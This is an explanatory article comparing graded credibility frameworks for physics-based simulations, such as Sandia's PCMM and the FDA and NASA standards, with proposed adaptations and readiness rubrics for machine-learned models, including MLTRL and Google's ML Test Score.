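# Grading the Credibility of Learned World Models and Machine Learning Systems

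## What is a graded credibility framework, and why do learned models not fit it?

A graded credibility framework is a scheme for judging how far people can rely on a computer model. Assessors collect several kinds of evidence about the model, such as tests of its code and comparisons with experiments, and score each kind on a short scale of ordered levels. Engineers developed these schemes for simulations, which are programs that solve physical equations to predict how a reactor, an aircraft or a medical implant will behave. Machine learning now produces models that make similar predictions without physical equations, so assessors have nothing to score on some of the scales.

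Credibility here means trust in a model's predictive capability, based on all the available evidence. Pras Pathmanathan of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave this definition when presenting the agency's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024). The evidence always concerns a particular context of use, which is the engineering term for the decision a model supports, the conditions it covers and how much the decision relies on its output. In Pathmanathan's example, the question is whether a metal implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loading, and the context of use is to combine simulation results with physical fatigue tests to estimate a safety factor. A manufacturer who dropped the physical tests would be running the same simulation in a different context of use, and would need better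 evidence for it.

### Why engineers rate simulations

Simulation is most useful where testing is impossible, but errors are also hardest to notice there. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) wrote *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* with nuclear power plants, underground storage of nuclear waste and the safety of nuclear weapons in mind. All three worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for the US nuclear weapons programme. No one can wait thousands of years to compare a forecast about buried waste with the outcome, so a decision maker has to judge the forecast largely by how analysts produced it.

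They had heard colleagues offer shortcuts. Some held that the simulation with the more detailed physics must predict better. Oberkampf and his co-authors "flatly reject" this, since two decades of large risk assessments had shown that software quality, numerical error, validation and uncertainty analysis matter too. Others were content to trust whatever an outstanding scientist produced, to which the reply was that no individual can carry an analysis of that size. Their own proposal, the Predictive Capability Maturity Model or PCMM, scores six credibility elements:

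- Geometric fidelity: how closely the model reproduces the shape and make-up of the real object, at the top level down to gaps and fasteners.
- Physics models: how far the model rests on physical law, and how much tuning to data it needs.
- Code verification: showing that the software correctly implements the intended mathematical method.
- Solution verification: estimating the numerical error in a particular computed result.
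- Validation: comparing predictions with independent observations to judge whether the model is accurate enough for its use. (PCMM itself stops at measuring the accuracy and leaves "enough" to the decision maker.)
- Uncertainty quantification: estimating how far a prediction may be wrong, and from which causes.

The two kinds of verification need explaining because learned models have trouble with them. Computers can rarely solve the equations of physics exactly, so a program divides space into a mesh of small cells and time into steps, and computes approximate values. If the cells have width *h*, the error of a correct program shrinks roughly as *Ch^p*, where *C* is a constant and the exponent *p* is known from theory for each numerical method. To check the code, an analyst can make up a solution, work out which problem it would solve, and run the program on that problem with finer and finer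 meshes. With *p* = 2, halving *h* should cut the error to a quarter. If the error falls more slowly, the code may contain a bug, or the mesh may still be too coarse.

Nobody knows the exact answer to the real problem, so solution verification estimates the error from the difference between runs. If a coarse mesh gives the result *f₁* and a mesh twice as fine gives *f₂*, the error left in *f₂* is about (*f₂* − *f₁*)/(2^*p* − 1), an estimate known as Richardson extrapolation. Both checks assume that an exact solution exists for the program to approach.

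### From level 0 to level 3

Each element gets a level from 0, where the model rests on little except the analyst's own judgement, to 3, where independent reviewers have examined formal, detailed evidence. Assessors may give fractions, such as 1.5 for an element halfway between levels 1 and 2. In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues call PCMM an expert elicitation tool, a structured way of drawing out specialists' opinions, so the scores are judgements rather than measurements.

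The uncertainty quantification row shows how the levels build up. It depends on the distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from inherent randomness, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Weld strength varies from one joint to the next however much we study it, so that uncertainty is aleatory. Uncertainty about a fixed quantity that nobody has measured precisely is epistemic, because better measurement would reduce it. The row also refers to sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs affect the result most.

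| Level | Decision it suits | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low consequence, minimal reliance on the simulation, e.g. a scoping study | Judgement only. Analysts run deterministic calculations and do not address uncertainties or sensitivities. |
| 1 | Moderate consequence, some reliance, e.g. design support | Analysts carry aleatory and epistemic uncertainty through the model without telling them apart. Sensitivity studies are informal, and many strong assumptions remain. |
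| 2 | High consequence, high reliance, e.g. support for qualifying a component | Analysts keep the two kinds apart from inputs to results, measure sensitivity to most parameters, and estimate the numerical error that this propagation adds. Some strong assumptions remain. There is some peer review. |
| 3 | High consequence, decision rests on the simulation, e.g. certification | Analysts treat both kinds comprehensively, test sensitivity to parameters and to the choice of model, and show that propagation errors are small. No significant assumptions remain. Independent peers review the work. |

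The middle column shows how a project decides which level to require. The required level rises with the harm a wrong decision would do and with how much the decision relies on the model. NASA-STD-7009 came out of the agency's reforms after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, and its current revision is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). It classifies simulations by the same two factors, on a grid with five levels of consequence and five of influence. ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, combines the two factors into a single "model risk" and sets the rigour of the evidence according to that risk.

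Oberkampf and colleagues insist that assessors first establish the level each element has reached and only then compare it with the level the project requires. In their worked example, a simulation reaches [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0] on the six elements, in the order listed above, while the project requires [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3]. The simulation falls short on four elements, including uncertainty quantification, where it is three levels too low.

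Managers tend to want one number instead of six, but the Sandia report objects that averaging the elements is like working out the strength of a chain by averaging its links. The outcome of an assessment is therefore a credibility profile, the set of levels a model reaches, one for each element. The report concedes that the pressure for an average can be irresistible, and suggests giving the minimum and maximum alongside it. Scores mainly record the work done and are only indirectly a sign of a good model, so a higher profile doesn't necessarily mean that the predictions have become more accurate. For example, if analysts study the effect of varying weld strength for the first time, their uncertainty score might go from 0 to 1. The prediction has not changed, but the decision maker now has some idea of its spread.

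Neither validation nor uncertainty quantification may score more than two levels above the weaker of the two verification elements, because numerical error affects the comparison with experiment. Nobody can tell what good agreement shows about the physics without knowing how large that error is.

### Deriving a model and training one

A learned world model is a model trained on data to predict how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. A driving model, for example, might learn from camera footage paired with the driver's steering and braking. Given the last few seconds of footage and a proposed action, it generates what the camera would record next, although no engineer has given it rules for how traffic behaves or how tyres grip. In science, the inputs are more often physical conditions than actions. A typical example is a network that takes the state of a glacier and predicts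 how fast the ice moves.

In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) use such a case, the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland, to compare the two ways of building a model. They adapt the example loosely from a study by He and co-workers.

The older way starts from physics and then adds numerical methods. The nonlinear Stokes equations describe ice accurately, including how it flows more easily under shear, but they take a lot of computation to solve, so modellers often use a simpler set called the shallow-shelf approximation. He et al. represented the ice's thickness and velocity by functions that are linear on each mesh cell, solved the nonlinear equations by Newton iteration (repeated linear corrections to a guess) and advanced the ice in time steps.

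The newer way starts from examples. The modeller collects pairs of inputs *xᵢ* and outputs *vᵢ*, here the thickness of the ice and the friction beneath it as input and the velocity as output. After choosing the width and depth of a neural network *f*, the modeller has an optimisation algorithm adjust the network's weights *θ*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the mean squared error

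(1/*N*) Σ ‖*f_θ*(*xᵢ*) − *vᵢ*‖²

as small as it can. Conservation of mass or momentum enters only if the modeller builds it in or the data happen to teach it. Jakeman and colleagues describe derived models as deductive and learned ones as inductive, and warn that the relationships a network picks up may not be causal.

The glacier model is relatively easy to assess for a learned model. The network contains no equations itself, but its training velocities came from a shallow-shelf simulation, so an analyst can compare the network with the equations used in that simulation. The complete ice-sheet model is also a hybrid, combining known equations with learned components. For a network trained on dashcam footage, an analyst has no such equations to use for comparison.

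NASA defines calibration as adjusting parameters in a model to improve its agreement with reference data, which on a plain reading would include training a neural network. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish the two. Training sets the weights, while calibration comes later, keeps the weights fixed and searches for the inputs that fit one real system at one time. For example, nobody can observe the friction under the Humboldt Glacier directly, so modellers look for the friction field with which the trained network best reproduces recent measurements of surface velocity before they run the model forward.

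Validation needs data that neither step has used. For the glacier, this could be the recent retreat or advance of the grounding line, where the ice lifts off its bed and begins to float. The usual machine learning test uses examples held back from the same pool as the training data. It does not count as validation in this sense, because it gives little evidence of how the model performs under conditions outside that pool. The forecast people want, the change in the glacier's mass by 2100, lies beyond all the observations.

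### What becomes of the six elements

The mismatch is clearest in how PCMM grades physics. It classes any model that consists entirely of statistical fits to experimental data as "fully empirical" and puts it at level 0, with a warning not to use it outside the range of that data. A network trained only on observations meets that description however well it predicts. The rule makes sense for a curve drawn through a few measurements, but it gives all learned models the same lowest grade, so it cannot help anyone choose between a good one and a bad one.

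Solution verification fails for another reason. It estimates how far a computed result is from the exact solution of some equations, and a purely learned model has no equations to solve. Erin Acquesta, a mathematician at Sandia, makes this point in her slides (Acquesta (2024), in *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*), though she adds that similar principles must still apply. When a network imitates a simulation, the distance exists, but Jakeman and colleagues find it hard to estimate. There is no general procedure for refining a network the way one refines a mesh, and its error often stops falling because training has settled in a poor local solution. Part of code verification still applies, since any program can have version control and unit tests. But the convergence test is mostly unusable, because theory doesn't give an expected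 convergence rate for most neural networks.

Because of PCMM's cap, a learned model that scores 0 on solution verification cannot exceed level 2 on validation or uncertainty quantification, even after exhaustive comparison with reality, and level 3 is the level meant for certification. Whether this is unfair is debatable. The cap exists to keep numerical error from confounding a test of the physics, and a purely learned model contains no explicit physics to test. But the cap also reflects the worry that a model may match the data for the wrong reasons, which applies at least as strongly to a neural network.

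The remaining elements are easier to apply to learned models. Acquesta, who has proposed replacements for the other four, thinks validation and uncertainty quantification transfer readily, while granting that many difficulties remain. Uncertainty quantification is harder for a learned model because the finite sample of training data adds error, and so does the training process, since two runs with different random starting points end in different weights. Geometric fidelity was already somewhat flexible, since the 2007 report allowed other notions of representation for circuit models and for simulations of interacting agents.

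The FDA avoided the difficulty by limiting its guidance to first-principles models and the first-principles parts of hybrid models, leaving out stand-alone machine learning. The six elements apply to a purely learned model roughly as follows.

| PCMM element | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric fidelity | Changes meaning | There may be no drawing or mesh to inspect; the question becomes how well the data represent the system. |
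| Physics models | No object | The model is fully empirical, hence level 0 by definition. A hybrid model keeps whatever known equations it contains. |
| Code verification | Changes meaning | Software testing carries over; convergence tests usually lack a theoretical rate. |
| Solution verification | No object | Without equations there is no exact solution. Analysts can still compare a network that imitates a simulation with the original. |
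| Validation | Carries over | Comparison with independent observations does not depend on how the model came about. |
| Uncertainty quantification | Carries over | The task is the same, with extra error from finite training data and from training itself. |

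## How have simulation credibility frameworks been rewritten for machine learning?

Sandia, where PCMM began, has kept a six-element table for machine learning but changed the contents of most elements. Others have dropped the table. Jakeman and colleagues wrote a list of recommendations, a group of medical modellers and the FDA wrote sequences of steps, and an engineer at the US nuclear regulator started again from axioms. They disagree about whether learned models need their own framework.

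### Sandia's new elements

Oldfield presented an early version of Sandia's mapping in *Scientific ML for National Security* (2023), and Acquesta presented a slightly revised version in 2024. Geometric fidelity becomes data representation, and physics models become domain awareness. The two verification elements merge into one, code and solution evaluation. This leaves room for explainability, which is how well people can find out why a model gives its outputs.

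A learned model depends on data from the start, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* explains, so an assessor has to check first whether the data represent the right population. Geometry still matters, but it becomes a question about the data. For a network that predicts the drag on wings, the assessor asks which shapes the training set includes.

The physics element became domain awareness because people apply machine learning to more than physical systems and want to preserve more than physical principles. In an epidemic model, for example, people who leave the infected group must enter another group, which is an accounting rule rather than a physical law. But Sandia's published question for this element covers only which physical phenomena the model must preserve and whether it captures them.

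Code and solution evaluation replaces verification because a learned model does not start from equations. Oldfield suggested reconsidering the terminology and making more use of machine learning practitioners' existing methods. Acquesta calls code and solution evaluation one of the hardest elements to define. One difficulty is that the universal approximation theorem, the best-known theorem about neural networks, guarantees only that a large enough network can closely match any continuous function. Training may still fail to find that network. Acquesta includes explainability because machine learning researchers have relied on explanations to win people's trust, so someone should assess how mature those explanations are.

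Sandia's accounts differ on these last two elements. The laboratory's article lists "code correctness" and "solution explainability" instead. An assessor using these elements checks the quality of the software and whether the model's customers can understand its solutions, but not how far training stopped short of the best attainable result. A team with a badly trained network could still do well on both if its code was tidy and its explanations were clear. Acquesta's version is safer because it explicitly includes evaluating the solution.

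Validation and uncertainty quantification stay because machine learning already has research on both. The summary of a talk by Acquesta marks them "unchanged", which is a little optimistic. In Sandia National Laboratories' article, validation checks whether predictions agree with true values not used in training, so an ordinary held-out test set is enough. But Jakeman and colleagues want evidence from outside the pool of training data, as the glacier example showed. The 2007 description of level 3 for uncertainty also requires analysts to show that numerical propagation errors are small, and it isn't obvious what they would have to show for a purely learned model.

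To use the adapted table, an organisation needs descriptions of the levels as well as names for the elements, and explainability seems to be the only new element with public levels. Goode, Acquesta and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Maturity Level of Machine Learning Explanations*, set out to adapt the whole table and supplied levels for explainability, from no explanations at 0 to comprehensive, assessed explanations at 3. They want to keep a useful feature of PCMM, which is that assessors check whether a team has met a requirement without prescribing the method. Their poster from March 2025 still labelled these levels "current state". For the data element, Sandia's catalogue lists *Data Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning*, by Neal, Bays and colleagues, but provides no abstract.

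| PCMM element | Sandia's version for machine learning | What an assessor examines | Public level descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric fidelity | Data representation | Whether the data represent the population of interest | None apparent |
| Physics models | Domain awareness | Whether the model preserves the phenomena it should | None apparent |
| Code verification and solution verification | Code and solution evaluation | Software quality and the accuracy of the trained solution | None apparent |
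| (no counterpart) | Explainability | Whether people can understand the model's outputs, and whether the explanations are credible | Proposed levels 0 to 3 |
| Validation | Validation | Agreement with true values not used in training | Those of 2007 |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | Which sources of uncertainty analysts can reduce, and which they cannot | Those of 2007 |

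So an assessor can currently grade three of the six elements against published descriptions, and can only collect evidence for the other three. It is also unclear whether PCMM's cap still applies. The cap limits validation and uncertainty scores to the weaker of two verification scores, but Sandia has merged the two verification elements into one that has no public scale.

### Recommendations without levels

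Jakeman and colleagues decline to write a rigid checklist. They give 16 recommendations for scientific machine learning, in four groups:

- Problem definition has four. Modellers should state their prior knowledge and the model's purpose; specify the domains for verification, calibration, validation and application; choose the quantities of interest with care; and select and document the model's structure.
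- Verification has two, which are to test the code on idealised problems and to test the accuracy of solutions on realistic benchmarks.
- Validation has three: calibrate probabilistically, validate against requirements that follow from the purpose, and quantify the uncertainty of predictions.
- Continuous credibility building has the other seven. It begins with records of what the data contain, how they affect the model and how analysts processed them.

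This framework stays closer to simulation practice than Sandia's version does, and it keeps both kinds of verification under their old names. Its main addition is an initial step in which the team writes down the application and validation domains. For the Humboldt Glacier, the application domain extends to 2100 but the validation domain ends with today's observations, so the team can see the gap before it trains anything. Probabilistic calibration would give a range of friction fields that fit the measured velocities, whereas an ordinary search would return only the best one.

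The 16 recommendations avoid being a checklist, but as a result they have no scale. A reviewer could use them to notice that a team had skipped calibration, but not to determine what level a high-consequence decision requires, which was the purpose of the middle column of PCMM's table.

### The In Silico World consensus and causal knowledge

In silico medicine uses computer models in place of, or alongside, experiments on patients and animals. A handful of experts wrote the *Consensus statement on the credibility assessment of machine learning predictors* (Aldieri, Gamage and colleagues, 2025). The In Silico World Community of Practice has 747 members, and all 35 who took part in the consensus process supported the text. The paper refers to 12 statements, but only ten appear because the numbering skips 005 and 009.

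In the fourth and most demanding statement, Aldieri and colleagues hold that predicting a quantity requires some causal knowledge about the system. Explicit causal knowledge consists of hypotheses that have survived repeated attempts to refute them, such as the laws of physics. Implicit causal knowledge may be contained in a large data set, but modellers can directly observe only correlations there. They can become confident that a correlation is causal only by trying hard to refute it with additional test sets. A learned model can therefore meet the requirement, but its modellers have to establish through testing the kind of causal knowledge that a physical model takes from earlier science.

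They also use "credibility" more strictly than PCMM's developers did. For them it is the lowest accuracy a predictor shows over every possible state of the system. Nobody can measure that, since it would take infinitely many experiments, so they estimate it in seven steps:

1. Define the context of use and the largest error, *ε*, at which a prediction is still useful.
2. Find a source of true values, which must be measurements with errors at least ten times smaller than *ε*.
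3. Measure the prediction error at a sample of points. At every point tested it must be below *ε*.
4. Identify the possible sources of the error.
5. Divide the error among these sources.
6. Check that each part has the distribution one would expect of it.
7. Examine whether routine use could bring in biases that the experiments did not reveal.

If doctors could tolerate an error of 10 mmHg in a predicted blood pressure, for instance, the reference instrument would have to be accurate to 1 mmHg. The error tolerance applies to the worst case tested, so a model with one prediction that was off by 15 mmHg would fail even if its average error were low.

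Most of the procedure is the same for simulation models and learned models. In step 5, simulation modellers can already use verification, validation and uncertainty quantification to divide up the error. For learned models, the consensus paper only assumes that similar methods can be devised. This is a large assumption, because the paper describes the step as even harder than identifying the sources of error.

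The main difference is in step 7. Modellers who work from a physical law know which inputs matter, so their remaining worry is whether someone will use the model outside its limits. A learned model may use inputs it doesn't need or lack one it does. If every patient in the training set took the same dose of a drug, for example, the data would not show that the dose matters, and a model that left it out would fail when a hospital changed the dose. Aldieri and colleagues call such a quantity "silent".

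They offer two remedies. Regulators can certify the model only for cases similar to its test sets, and widen the permitted use as new test data arrive. Developers can add a safety layer that compares each new patient with the training population and warns the doctor, or withholds the prediction, if the patient doesn't belong to it. For the safety layer, developers have to record more data than the model uses. If the model uses five quantities out of 20, they must still record all 20 for every patient in the training and test sets, because any of the unused 15 might be the silent one.

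The scheme is limited by its assumptions that every necessary quantity is observable and that modellers know the range over which each one is valid. These assumptions may hold for a predictor of bone strength, but they are much less likely to hold for a driving model, where the next few seconds depend partly on what other drivers intend.

Aldieri and colleagues also disagree with Sandia about explainability. They consider it desirable, but argue that an explanation doesn't show whether or when a prediction is unacceptably wrong, so explainability can't measure credibility as they define it. Goode and colleagues partly concede this, warning that explanations are themselves approximations of the model and need assessment. An assessor using Sandia's table can treat a high explainability score as an aid to finding errors, but still needs to measure them.

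### The FDA's risk-based steps

The FDA's guidance on simulation in medical devices leaves out stand-alone machine learning. For drugs, the agency wrote a separate draft, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and excludes their use in drug discovery. A company that wants to rely on such a model would go through seven steps:

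1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan to establish the model's credibility in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

The ideas behind the first three steps come from ASME V&V 40, a standard written specifically for physics-based models. They transfer easily to machine learning because they concern the decision rather than how the model works. As with the metal implant, a model that replaces physical tests needs more evidence than one that supplements them, whether it is learned or physics-based.

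The change comes in the fourth step, where the plan has to describe the model and its data, training and evaluation. The data should be relevant, which includes having enough representative participants, and reliable, meaning accurate, complete and traceable. The FDA wants assessments to be stricter when model risk is higher, but it does not define graded levels for data quality or any other factor. Companies propose what they consider sufficient, and the agency encourages them to discuss it early. This flexibility suits an agency that receives very different kinds of models, but it makes companies' assessments hard to compare.

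Aldieri and colleagues reviewed the FDA's draft and judged that it complements their own scheme, since the FDA starts from risk and they start from an error threshold. Combining the two makes sense because a risk rating alone doesn't specify how much error is acceptable, and an error threshold needs some account of what happens when the error exceeds it.

The guidance is still not final, as far as public records show. Comments closed in April 2025. The FDA's page still marked it as a draft and "not for implementation" in March 2026, and the US health department's database still listed it as a draft in July. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior staff had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. In January 2026, the FDA and its European counterpart published joint principles, which are voluntary for companies.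 Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) summarises these principles, which also call for a risk-based approach and a clear context of use.

### One framework or two?

Joshua Kaizer has reviewed models of reactor safety at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2006. He also chairs VVUQ 70, the ASME subcommittee on verification, validation and uncertainty quantification for machine learning, which has recently begun writing a credibility framework for learned models. Engineers have fitted models to data for more than a century, so in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Kaizer asks what makes machine learning different and why assessors should treat machine-learned models differently from other fitted models.

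His proposal covers learned models that predict physical values. He assumes that any framework able to judge such a model must also be able to judge a physics-based one. He treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven models, one in which people know more than the current data show. Suppose an engineer hangs ten weights on a spring and fits a line to the stretch. The line alone is a data-driven model. Now suppose she also knows the law of elasticity and the load at which the spring will deform permanently. This knowledge may not change the line's predictions, but it gives her more evidence for trusting them at weights she never tried, and a reason to distrust them beyond that load.

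Kaizer also objects that most credibility frameworks are themselves data-driven. Experts compile them from errors they have met before, so the frameworks may miss new kinds of error. He begins instead with axioms, truths that must hold of any credible learned model, and an assessor judges whether the evidence reasonably demonstrates each one. The approach is attractive for a young technology with a short record of failures, but it is hard to evaluate because Kaizer presented it without a paper and the abstract doesn't list the axioms. Axioms can also miss kinds of error that their author didn't imagine. No standard has followed so far. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* page lists VVUQ 70 among its subcommittees, but its list of published and upcoming standards contains none from that group.

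Hybrid models give the best reason for a single framework. Acquesta works with epidemic models in which ordinary equations describe infection and recovery and a neural network supplies the effect of quarantine. With two frameworks, an assessor would have to rate the equations and the network separately, even though one can affect the other. According to the summary of Acquesta's talk, adding a neural quarantine term to a more detailed Sandia disease model shifted the best values of the model's ordinary parameters. A rating of the equations made before that change would no longer apply to the equations in use.

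Some tests, however, make sense for only one kind of model. Mesh refinement applies to physics-based simulations, for example, while a search for silent inputs in the training set applies to learned models. Kaizer himself raises the concern that a framework broad enough for every model may be of little use for any particular one. The consensus also argues, in step 7, that physical knowledge guarantees the right list of inputs and training data do not.

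That argument is weaker than it looks, because physical and biological models omit things too. The classic epidemic equations are an explicit causal model, but Acquesta rates them "NOT Credible" because they have no term for quarantine. A known law gives modellers some reason, strong or weak, to think their list of inputs is complete. Learned models therefore differ from these models in degree, which favours Kaizer's view.

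It would be sensible to require every model to satisfy the same set of claims, with different tests for different kinds of model. The seven steps of the consensus already come close to this. It is still unclear how much testing makes up for the lack of a known law. PCMM puts every fully empirical model at level 0 for physics, however well tested. No later scheme has a better way to weigh testing against the lack of a known law, and until one does, assessors using a common framework will have to rely on their own judgement for the hardest comparison.

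| Scheme | What it keeps | What it replaces or adds | What it leaves ungraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia (Acquesta; Goode and colleagues) | Table of elements, levels 0 to 3, validation, uncertainty quantification | Data, domain awareness and explainability in place of geometry and physics; merged verification | Data, domain awareness, code and solution evaluation |
| Jakeman and colleagues | Verification, calibration, validation | Problem definition; continuous documentation | Everything |
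| In Silico World (Aldieri and colleagues) | Context of use, division of error by source | Worst-case error threshold; search for silent inputs | Everything; a model passes or fails at the threshold |
| FDA draft | Question of interest, context of use, model risk | A plan describing model, data, training and evaluation | The evidence; only the risk varies by degree |
| Kaizer | The aim of covering physics-based models | Axioms in place of lists drawn from experience | No levels described |

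### Trials on real models

Kirsch, Rider and Fathi carried out the fullest trial of a PCMM-style assessment in *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*. They trained a neural network to predict the lift and drag of the NACA 0012, a standard symmetrical wing section, using simulations of turbulent flow at many combinations of speed, Reynolds number (which compares inertia with viscosity) and angle of attack. They documented the dataset and estimated the uncertainty from both the simulation and the network. To test the network, they compared its predictions with experiments, and compared its performance near the edges of the training range with its performance further inside. They also held back several points to check their estimate of the validation error.

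The study shows that a PCMM-based list can organise the work, but its abstract reports no error figures and no level for any element. The case is also favourable because the network imitates a simulation that analysts can rerun whenever they need another comparison point.

Acquesta's epidemic study has a clearer result, though it tests methods of gathering evidence and doesn't award levels. It used synthetic data from a network with known parameter values, so it could check whether training on part of the data recovered those values. Training recovered them from limited data on some of the model's states, but failed when the only data were the final number of recovered people, because too many different epidemics end with the same number. The distribution of plausible parameters was wide and sometimes had several peaks. An assessor who looked only at the fit to the final count could have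 passed a model that was wrong about the course of the epidemic.

Beyond these two, the record consists mostly of announcements. Sandia National Laboratories says it tested and refined its framework on a broad set of prototype examples, but its article gives no results. Sandia's *Credibility in Scientific Machine Learning* (2021) describes plans to check the training data for a classifier of signals from weapons-stockpile tests. *Challenges and Opportunities in Credibility Assessment of Computational Models*, by Behandish, Stinville and colleagues, applies the FDA's steps to engineering. Its example is a set of AI models that predict within days how metal alloys will withstand fatigue and creep, which takes weeks or months to measure directly. According to the abstract, the paper will identify gaps and offer guidelines, but the abstract gives no verdict on the models. None of this work rates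 several learned models and then checks whether the ones with better ratings predict better.

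## What do readiness levels and test rubrics for machine learning measure?

Companies that put machine learning into products have written their own scoring schemes, mostly after problems in production, such as a data supplier changing a format without warning or a team being unable to repeat the training run that produced last month's model. These readiness levels and test rubrics publicly describe how to earn each level or point, which most of the schemes adapted from simulation do not. But they mainly grade how a team builds and runs a system, and a well-run system can still make bad predictions.

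### Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels

A readiness level is a stage on a scale from first research to proven operation. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), NASA began using such levels in the 1970s to judge whether a technology was mature enough for space, and settled on a scale from 1 to 9 in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) proposed a lighter version for machine learning. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) then expanded it into Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL). The expansion was a response to a common practice in industry, where a team adjusts a pretrained model on its own data and releases it without the work that MLTRL places at levels 5 to 7.

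| Level | Stage | Data the team needs | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | None yet, but the team considers what will be available | Mathematical validity and possible usefulness |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | A representative sample, which may be synthetic | Scientific rigour of early experiments |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Benchmarks, or simulated data close to real conditions | Whether results support the research claims and others can reproduce them |
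| 3 | System development | Much the same, with fixed subsets for testing | Software practice and version control |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Real data from the intended application | Usefulness in practice; data quality, privacy and security |
| 5 | Machine learning "capability" | The same, in pipelines that more people can use | Completion of the research-stage checks; draft product requirements |
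| 6 | Application development | Data from other sources, and inputs altered to cause errors | Code quality, product requirements and legal compliance |
| 7 | Integration | Test sets for the whole system, and rules for managing data | Data pipelines and test suites |
| 8 | Flight-ready | Automatic logging of data and performance | Every technical and product requirement |
| 9 | Deployment | Continuing logs and inspection | Whether the running system should return to an earlier level |

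A team that uses an off-the-shelf model can start at level 3, but may not skip levels after that. Each level ends with a gated review, in which a panel either "graduates" the technology or lists the tasks that remain. The panel grows from just the head of the research team at level 0 to representatives of everyone with a stake in the product at level 8. Every review also includes an ethics checklist.

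Level 7 has the most demanding tests. The team runs critical scenarios from the intended use and compares successive models on a fixed "golden dataset". The team also uses metamorphic testing, which checks whether related inputs give properly related outputs. If someone mirrors a floor plan, the predicted paths should be mirrored too. Lavin and colleagues expect these tests to reduce underspecification, in which training can produce many models that score equally on tests but behave differently in use.

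The team records its progress on a TRL card, which grows with each level. The published example describes an assistant for examining brain tissue, which was then at level 4. The card lists accuracy above 0.97 on the five main brain cancers. It also lists the assumption that training and production images come from exactly the same sensor, and the need to retrain the whole model for a new imaging source. The intended use is restricted to work alongside a human expert. The card is much more useful than the level for judging credibility because only the card gives the conditions under which the accuracy figure holds.

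Technology can also move down the scale, through what Lavin and colleagues call switchbacks. In a discovery switchback, the team returns one component to an earlier level, for example from level 4 to level 2, because integration exposed a technical gap. In a review switchback, reviewers order the return, often because funding or priorities have changed. An embedded switchback is planned from the beginning, such as a path from level 9 back to level 4. A component that moves back loses its level and has to pass the later reviews again. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or lower.

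A system with several parts is assigned the lowest level among them. If a data pipeline and a user interface have reached level 8 but the model is at level 4, the system is at level 4. As with PCMM, averaging the levels would let a team hide an immature model behind polished software.

However, the lowest component level is only an upper limit on the whole system's readiness, because parts that work separately may fail together. Lavin and colleagues describe a recycling app built from components that other projects had already validated, and report that combining them still caused many difficulties. A slight decline in the app's first vision model might go unnoticed until an unusual image made the whole app fail. Level 7 is meant to find such problems, but Lavin and colleagues concede that there is no general, principled method for tracing errors and uncertainties through a complex AI system.

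### The ML Test Score

Google's rubric is narrower and gives points for specific tests. In 2017, Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score*, listed 28 tests in four groups of seven:

- Data tests cover, among other things, whether a schema records what each input should look like, whether every input is worth its cost, and whether the pipeline protects privacy.
- Model tests include tuning, comparison with a simpler model, and performance on important slices of the data, such as users in one country.
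- Infrastructure tests ask whether training is reproducible, and whether operators can try a new model on a little live traffic and quickly restore the old one.
- Monitoring tests look for trouble after release, such as stale models, falling prediction quality, or inputs that the live system computes differently from the training code.

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting and circulating the results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The points in each group add up to at most 7, and the final score is the smallest of the four sums:

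*S* = min(*S*_data, *S*_model, *S*_infrastructure, *S*_monitoring)

A system that scores 0 is "more of a research project" than a product. Scores above 3 and up to 5 indicate strong automated testing, suitable for mission-critical systems, and anything higher is exceptional. The score is the minimum across kinds of testing, so a team with perfect monitoring and no data tests scores 0. MLTRL's lowest-part rule has the same purpose but applies to components.

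Each test is an assertion, and Breck and colleagues tell teams to fix the system if the assertion is false. However, teams earn points for running the test, whatever the result. A team that automatically confirmed every night that its model was inadequate for one country would still earn the full point, although that would defeat the purpose of the rubric.

The scoring makes more sense as an incentive. Breck and colleagues modelled it on an earlier Google programme that had persuaded teams to test their software, and they weighted all tests equally so that teams could choose where to begin. The rubric seems to have worked as a checklist when they interviewed 36 Google teams. One team found that a thousand-line file producing its model's inputs had no tests. Another realised that it had no way to notice poor predictions confined to a single country. No test was used by more than 80% of the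 teams. The check for differences between training and live inputs was among the least used, although such differences had caused production problems for many teams.

Teams that worked only with images or audio told the interviewers that many of the data tests did not seem to apply. This matters for learned world models, which often train on video. Breck and colleagues reply that people can still inspect raw images for skewed samples or for backgrounds that happen to correlate with the right answer. Such an inspection is less definite than checking a table of inputs against a schema.

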